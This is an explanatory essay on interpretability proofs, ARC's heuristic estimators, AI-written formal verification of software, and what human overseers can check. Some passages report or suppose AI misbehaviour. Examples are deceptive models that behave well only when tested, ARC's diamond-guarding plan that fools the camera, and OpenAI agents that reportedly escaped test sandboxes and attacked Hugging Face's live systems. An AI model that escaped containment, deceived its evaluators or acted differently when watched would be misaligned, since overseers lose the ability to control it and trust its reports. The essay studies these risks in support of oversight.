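Later work used this method to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two operations, such as shuffles of five objects, into one. It turned its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs of better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations on accuracy and simplicity.

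### When small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Simplifying the result of that multiplication causes only a small error. Simplifying each table before multiplying would save more work, but the small errors might reinforce one another, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

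To see why, suppose a result contains 10,000 errors, each +1 or −1 in no particular pattern. They mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of around 100. If a proof can't rule out that all the errors have the same sign, it must allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up in a network. If so, the problem will get worse in networks with many layers.

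### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported this work, took the result as a reason to look for something other than proof. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside it, Jacob Hilton argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks because it is so hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but there is good informal reason to expect it because the digits show no pattern that would favour one over another.

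A heuristic explanation makes this kind of reasoning explicit. It gives a best estimate of a quantity, such as a network's accuracy, based on the structure identified so far and the assumption that there is no more. Finding more structure may change the estimate, but no later discovery can overturn a valid proof. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows the proof by triples but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's guarantee was, but it does not certify the network's accuracy.

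ARC wants an algorithm to produce such estimates. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) calls it a heuristic estimator. Like a proof assistant's kernel, it takes a mathematical question and an argument, but it returns a number instead of accepting or rejecting a proof. *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without further information, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 90. An argument that the digit for 101 is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a second argument that the digit for 102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After an argument for each of the twenty digits, the estimate is exact.

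In this example, someone could also mislead the estimator by presenting only the square roots whose digit is 8 or 9. Every argument would be correct, but the estimate would be too high. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* gives cases in which selective arguments like these keep an estimator from reaching a reasonable value in finite time. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but also finds obstacles to building an accurate estimator that meets this requirement.

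To compare explanations, ARC counts how much surprise remains, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly predicting a fair coin flip. Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations, which is 256 bits of surprise if there is no explanation. One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three times in four on random inputs. That observation counts as 1 bit and leaves about 106, for a total of 107.

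The bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half. Wherever one has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates are placed to match. Checking this pattern takes 22 more bits, for a total of 23, and leaves nothing to explain, because a statement or its opposite is always true. The number of bits in the explanation corresponds to a proof's length, and the remaining surprise corresponds to the gap in its guarantee. In this case the best explanation is also a proof. For a circuit designed to scramble its inputs, the best explanation might be that its outputs are effectively random.

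### Explanations that nobody reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect people to understand its explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation of a large network might be as big and incomprehensible as the network itself, and that an algorithm would use it to predict the network's behavior. Thurston and Lange had very different explanations in mind. ARC's kind of explanation could fit Avigad's view of understanding as a set of abilities, but the abilities would belong to the software.

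The intended use is to estimate the risk of disasters too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can multiply the chances and get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three chances separately takes about three million tests, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

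The Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires such estimates to be "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that an estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on a hundred inputs chosen at random. An ordinary statistician would guess that it nearly always outputs 1, but a mechanistic estimator would count only those hundred 1s and estimate an average of about 0.0001. ARC accepts this seemingly perverse answer because the rule is meant for networks that might behave well whenever they are tested and badly otherwise. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a structural reason, and the estimator should change its answer only when it is given that reason.

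### The objection from brute facts

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. His main objection, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, is that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The full reason lies in American political history, so an explanation of the model has to accept the pairing as a brute fact, without explaining it. But if brute facts are allowed, someone could list "the model behaves well when asked to" as one. That behaviour needs explaining, because a deceptive model might behave well for bad reasons.

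Matolcsi also saw no way to decide where to spend effort. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. An algorithm rewarded for deep explanations might waste effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the question of deception.

In a 2026 reply posted under his article, ARC narrows the problem. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen. It accepts brute facts only about the data a model receives, and prefers simple ones, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama". The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would make a poor brute fact. This answer is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but nobody has tested it on a trained language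 model. ARC has postponed the problem of real-world data until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be disguised so thoroughly that nobody can practically learn more from its code than from running it. If training could produce weights like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the training and record structure as it forms. Dmitry Vaintrob, a former ARC intern, once thought that ARC's whole approach wrongly joined logic to statistics. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* he withdraws much of that criticism, but he still thinks any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle that everything has an explanation will fail in some cases.

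### Progress since 2024

Later work on proofs covers somewhat richer networks and makes narrower claims. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof about a component that earlier studies of networks for clock arithmetic had left unexplained. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) used automated solvers to check whether a small circuit extracted from a transformer makes the same decisions as a short reference program on every input in a stated range. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes an attention mechanism observed on one input and certifies that it persists for all inputs within a limited distance of that one. The certificate shows how far a researcher can trust the finding but, unlike the proofs by Gross and colleagues, doesn't bound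 the network's accuracy on all inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both compact proofs and circuit discovery with guarantees still work only on small models.

ARC's clearest success concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a simple layered network with random weights, without running it on any inputs. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes its averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions had an average squared error roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of computing. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

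The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples need, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within about 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computing would almost always find no such event and give an estimate of zero. But the method relies on the weights being random, which they no longer are after training. Hilton (2025) reported in *Low probability estimation* that, for small trained language models of one to four layers, the best black-box methods still estimated rare outputs better than methods that use the model's internals.

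Even tiny trained networks are difficult to understand. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest one it analyses has 10 weights and handles lists of two. The researchers used the weights to derive its error rate, about one in 13,000, with an explanation that takes about 40 bits. They then built a version by hand that is never wrong. They more or less understand a network with 32 weights.

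The next network they studied closely has 432 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what 5 of its 16 internal units roughly compute, and used the same idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, which is a good sign that they understand a way to solve the task. But they still can't derive the trained network's accuracy from its weights, and they would consider it a major breakthrough even to estimate it from the weights as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

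Gross and colleagues proved guarantees for networks about twenty times larger than this one. They could do this partly because a lower bound can ignore much of what a network does, and partly because their networks used a very simple mechanism. The largest language models have trillions of weights, and their tasks are far harder to specify than finding the largest of four numbers.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes that he can test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on randomly generated mathematics problems and see that it solves most of them, but he can't predict its success rate by analysing how it works. He is fairly confident that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network was. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers'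 work obsolete at about 10%.

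## Verified code and the needs of human overseers

Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who led the research on compact proofs, later founded the company Theorem to work on checking AI-written code. In October 2026 Theorem and Anthropic reported that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so the standard defences no longer suffice. Experts have been able to prove things about code for decades, but the work took years. The proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, meets its specification took about 20 person-years, while Claude's proofs took a few weeks.

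### From a test to a theorem

A library is code that many programs share for a common job, such as unpacking compressed files. Programmers look for crashes in libraries by fuzzing, in which a small test program feeds the library a stream of partly random inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for open-source projects. But a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a library crashes only when four particular bytes appear in one place, a purely random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of causing the crash. Real fuzzers do better than chance, but they can still miss a bug for years.

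Claude proved that the compiled versions of 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, an illegal use of memory or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code because it should always hold. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could establish the same result. Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, the proof assistant, formerly called Coq, that Gonthier used for the four-colour theorem, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

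A proof can cover every input by using an invariant, a fact that stays true at each step of the program. Suppose a program copies a name into a 16-byte space, one byte at a time, and checks before each copy that there is room. The invariant is that it has copied at most 16 bytes. This is true at the start, when it has copied none, and the check keeps it true at each step. By induction, it always holds, so the program never writes outside its space, however long the name is. If the programmer forgot the check, the induction fails at the seventeenth byte, which shows where the bug is. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a flaw of this general kind in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

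People still have to check that the 239 statements express what users mean by a program that doesn't crash. The statements differ only in details taken from the existing tests, so people don't have to read 239 unrelated specifications. All of them share a model of a RISC-V processor, a model of how Linux responds to the program, and a definition of a normal exit. The team at Anthropic and Theorem is responsible for getting this right. The company is also publishing the trusted components that were not yet public and has invited outsiders to verify the work.

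### What the theorem leaves out

The model covers a program with a single thread (one sequence of instructions) and a fixed amount of memory. Many programs run several threads at once, and these can interfere with one another. If two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5, both may read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover dynamic linking (loading shared code while a program runs) or abnormal behaviour by real hardware. Programs with several threads can be verified, as researchers at Yale did with an operating-system kernel in 2016.

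RISC-V is also fairly uncommon. Most laptops and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented what he believes is the first published proof to cover an entire x86 program running on Linux. Both projects prove theorems about the compiled program, so their users don't have to trust the compiler.

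Other limits come from the choice of what to prove. The theorem doesn't apply if an application uses a library in a way that none of the tests do. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem is about the fixed version, and users don't benefit until they install it. A program that never crashes can also be useless. The theorem would hold for a digital signature checker that accepts every forgery, or a file reader that rejects every file and exits. Someone therefore has to check that Claude's fixes didn't remove crashes by refusing files the library used to accept.

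Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about errors like the forged signatures, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such logic bugs rarely cause a failure that an automated tool can detect. Nobody can prove that software obeys an implicit rule until someone has written the rule down.

Claude also proved some stronger theorems, including that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Python has no official formal specification, so the team had to test whether the description was right. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs through the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed 99.95% of the time. The differences,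 in perhaps 850 programs, were known edge cases.

The blog kirancodes discusses another verified compression library, written in Lean. The library's main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. Two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The blogger had a Claude agent attack the library for a weekend, with over 105 million fuzzing runs. The agent found faults in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, and in the runtime code that Lean programs rely on.

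Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 when they examined three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers. They found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code that connected each system to the outside world, and none in the parts the proofs covered.

### Why few people need to read the proofs

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needs about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Someone reading all 180 million lines at one line a second, without sleeping, would need almost six years and would learn very little she could use elsewhere.

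In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification would fail. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, they thought that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it, and that nobody would do this for long mechanical proofs about code. They were right that people would not read such proofs, but later experience suggests that the proofs can deserve trust anyway. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, and could not make its verified part produce wrong code.

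The people who use these libraries want them not to crash, and nobody is hoping to find a new technique in the millions of lines of proof. A library's maintainers need to understand the fixes, because they will be responsible for the changed code, but they don't need to understand the proof. After each update, they can ask an AI system for a new one.

In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (2025), the computer scientist Kleppmann expects verified code to become normal. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. He adds that people could then use the code without looking at it, though he expects them to look at the specification, which he thinks will become the difficult part.

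### What an overseer has to do

Users of a library only have to decide whether to rely on it. Someone who oversees an AI system, and is responsible for what it does, has more to do:

- accept true claims and reject false ones;
- confirm that the claim or product is the one people wanted;
- foresee effects that nobody asked for;
- correct the work if it is wrong, or extend it;
- decide what to ask the system next.

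How much of the oversight a human overseer can do without understanding a system's work depends on what the system produces. Suppose a system far more capable than any person has produced a theorem, a verified library and a plan for several years of research.

| Task | Theorem | Verified library | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept true claims | A kernel does this | A kernel does this, within a model | People can check only some parts |
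| Confirm it is what people wanted | Read the statement | Read the specification and notice what is missing | Judge it against aims nobody has written down exactly |
| Foresee other effects | Usually little to foresee | Think about speed, leaks and the programs that use it | Think through every step |
| Correct or extend | Know the ideas, or ask the system | Change the specification and ask for a new proof | Know why each step is there |
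| Decide what to ask next | Know which questions matter | Know what users need | Know the field and what people value |

An overseer can do a good deal with a theorem without understanding its proof. In July 2026 somebody used Anthropic's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, note that a brief calculation verifies the counterexample. A theorem also has no effects until someone uses it, although a few would then have large ones. A fast method for factoring large numbers, for example, would break much of the encryption on the internet.

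A result that no one understands is harder to extend, and it is harder to choose the next question. Chuma and colleagues report Tao's observation that people who get results by prompting an AI system often can't answer questions about them or give a talk. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and few newcomers join the field. One company used AI to extend the method of Alpöge's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an overseer could likewise ask the system for extensions. But she would have to choose among them without knowing what made the first result work.

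The danger with the verified library is that its specification may omit something important. For example, a password checker might come with a proof that it accepts the right password and no other. If it compares the letters one by one and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out the password a letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, this takes at most 208 guesses, though there are about 209 billion possible passwords. The program is insecure even though the theorem is true. To fix this, an overseer has to understand passwords and attackers well enough to add a timing condition to the specification. She can then ask for a new program and proof without having to read either, because the kernel checks the proof.

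The research plan is different because no formal statement captures what people want from it. Gusev and Bernal Neira told their agents to make "real, correct, useful progress" and not to stop. Besides theoretical results, the agents proposed laboratory experiments that nobody has yet carried out. A kernel could check a calculation in such a plan, and ordinary software could check the budget, but neither could determine whether these were the right experiments, what else they might cause, or whether the system had a good reason for leaving others out. If step 40 of a plan for better batteries is to make an unfamiliar compound, the overseer has to judge whether the battery needs it, and if she asks the system, she has to judge its answer.

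Even a task with a clear score can have effects its overseers didn't foresee. Gusev and Bernal Neira recall that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments during internal cybersecurity tests. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Checking the agents' test answers would not have revealed the attack, because the harm came from how they went about the tests.

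An overseer can approve a plan in stages, each with a result she can measure before the next begins. This limits the damage from a bad plan, but it also slows down good plans and fails if an early step does irreversible harm.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend the method used for code to what AI systems do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system's actions will satisfy the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of a certain kind of accident.

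Suppose an AI system sets the dose for an insulin pump. The patient's blood sugar is 8, and the specification is that it must not fall below 4. According to the world model, each unit of insulin lowers it by between 1 and 2. Two units will leave it between 4 and 6, so the verifier accepts that dose. Three units could take it down to 2, so the verifier rejects that dose. The patient's doctor doesn't need to know how the system arrived at two units.

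Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a bolder case in 2023, in *Provably Safe Systems*. They called proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area. A proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find, so they thought people could safely use the work of a system much more intelligent than themselves. Theorem, a company with a similar aim, calls AI systems "untrusted generators" in a mission statement that appears in *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). It wants to use them in critical settings without fully understanding how they will behave in new situations.

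Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how this could work on a large scale. People define one rule that generates the specification for every task of a certain kind, and the amount of checked work can then grow without more human effort. The company tried this on translating from Rocq to Lean, and reports that it was 350 times faster than verification by hand. Translation suits the method because the specification is always that the new version must mean the same as the old one. The 239 theorems about test programs have a common rule too. It is hard to think of one for research plans, because the qualities of a good plan for studying batteries have little to do with those of a good plan for studying malaria.

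### Whether the difficulty only moves

Critics of this programme say it moves the difficulty into the specification and the world model. Kallel and El Louadi trace the objection to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof establishes relations among formal objects and can't establish that one of those objects matches a physical machine. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson applies the objection to the proposals by Dalrymple and Tegmark and their co-authors. He argues that for most serious threats from AI, people have neither an accurate enough model nor accurate enough measurements to put into it. A guarantee about equipment would also need continual inspection, because someone could damage or alter the equipment after the proof.

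If the patient using the insulin pump has just been running, a unit of insulin may lower her blood sugar by 3. The approved dose of two units would then lower it to 2, even though every step of the proof is correct.

Advocates can reply that a model may be cautious instead of precise. If it allows for anything from 0.5 to 4 per unit, the guarantee holds despite the run. But then the largest dose the verifier will accept is one unit, which might lower the patient's blood sugar only to 7.5. High blood sugar is also harmful, so this caution carries a medical risk. In general, the less people know about a system's surroundings, the more useful actions a guarantee will rule out.

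People who verify software professionally make a milder version of the criticism. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model formalize one of the company's tools. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news but say it doesn't show that the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. The cryptography company Axiom, which is not the one that formalized the Stacks Project, has people review the specification and the translation of the code into Lean, and says no human experts are needed after that.

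Specifications do contain mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in libcrux, a verified cryptography library. Its developer, Cryspen, had said that nobody had found bugs in the library's verified code. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys meant to resist quantum computers. The third was in a proof that the documentation described as complete. The report is one side's account of a bitter dispute.

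Moving the difficulty is still worthwhile if doing so reduces it, as it usually does for software. The fuzz-test theorems replace an impossible number of tests with one model and a short condition, and Kleppmann points out that writing a specification is far easier than writing the proof by hand. For actions in the world, the model may be harder to write than the proof. The proof about the insulin dose is one line of arithmetic, but the model behind it depends on everything that affects how a particular body responds to insulin. Guaranteed safe AI therefore looks most promising where engineers already have good models, as they do for aircraft controls or electricity grids, and least promising for open-ended research.

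Overseeing verified code requires people who can judge specifications. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes a two- to three-month online course to teach software engineers to use AI verification tools. It warns that beginners will struggle to tell valuable work from "proofslop".

### Understanding the system and its aims

On another view, an overseer needs to understand the system and its goals but doesn't need to examine each output. A hospital director can't follow every operation, but she can know what her surgeons are trained to do, when they tend to make mistakes and whether they put patients first. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person involved in designing or using it must understand what it can do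 and accept moral responsibility for it.

European law takes a similar approach. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", and monitor it for anomalies;
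- stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't require the overseer to follow the reasoning behind each output. If a power company used one of the verified libraries in such a system, its overseer would have to know that the guarantee doesn't cover threads or large inputs, but she wouldn't have to read any Rocq. The duty to interpret output correctly is close to confirming that a claim means what people think it means. The article barely covers extending a system's work or choosing its next task, perhaps because it was written for systems that sort job applications or recognize faces. For most uses of remote facial recognition, it requires two competent people to confirm a match separately.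 This works because people can compare faces for themselves, but there is no obvious equivalent for a plan that no one is competent to judge.

The Act also exempts systems that companies build and use solely for scientific research, which would include many AI provers. Article 22 of the EU's older data protection regulation gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions about them, but it contains little about what the human must understand.

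People who are legally required to oversee a system aren't necessarily able to do it. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't perform this role, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. In 2024 Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed more demanding conditions: an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, control over her own behaviour, and the right intentions. An overseer with a stop button has the power to intervene, but she still needs the facts to judge when to use it.

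Knowing a system's aims would help a lot with the research plan. If the overseer knew that the system was honest and trying to help, she could ask it about side effects and believe the answer. The Alignment Research Center explained in 2021 why this knowledge is hard to get. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people judge the system's plans by what a camera will show afterwards. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera looks perfect. The system may know that the diamond will be gone, but people have no reliable way to extract that knowledge. The same group still can't fully explain a trained network with 432 weights, so reading a superhuman system's aims from its weights is unlikely to be possible soon.

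Even a well-meaning system can misjudge what people want, so someone would still have to confirm that its plan is the one they had in mind.

### Relying on experts when no expert understands

A common reply to these worries is that people already rely on experts and instruments they don't understand. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or checked all the evidence. He argued that trusting other people can be more rational than thinking for oneself. If he is right, trusting an AI system seems to be nothing new.

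But people have reasons for trusting particular experts. In 2001, Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, the judgement of those who award credentials, signs of bias, and past success. Most of these become weaker if no human understands the subject. Other AI systems can give a second opinion, but they may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. Nobody would be qualified to award credentials. People also know roughly what might bias a doctor, such as money or pride, but much less about what might bias an AI system.

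Overseers who can't follow a proof can still judge the prover by its past success, or by its arguments if a machine can check them. Goldman pointed out that a person who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. A kernel gives an even better test for theorems because it checks the particular proof rather than relying on the prover's record.

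Medicine shows that people can reasonably rely on something that no expert understands. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but scientists still don't fully know how they cause unconsciousness. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out its main mechanism until 1971. The philosopher Alex John London used such examples in 2019 to argue that medical AI should have to be accurate and reliable, but not necessarily explainable.

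This is reasonable only under fairly specific conditions. Doctors have given the same drugs to millions of patients and can see within hours whether a patient wakes up. As a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or one in a thousand after 3,000 safe operations. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. That is a reasonable assumption for an anaesthetic, but a capable AI system might act differently because it is being tested.

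The verified libraries meet these conditions easily, because anyone can repeat the check and users will notice if a program crashes. A superhuman research plan hardly meets them, because people will carry it out only once, its results may take years to appear, and it may not closely resemble any earlier plan. A record of 3,000 good plans for small experiments would give some confidence in the next such plan, but much less in a plan to rebuild a country's electricity supply.

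People who rely on instruments have usually kept the ability to work without them, at least for a while. Chuma and colleagues cite early evidence that AI can erode this ability. After experienced doctors in Poland had used AI for a few months to spot growths during colonoscopies, the share of their examinations without AI that found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. In another study, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without AI. The Polish study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so something other than AI use may explain the drop. If the effect is real, an overseer who relies on a system for long enough may lose the skill needed to correct it.
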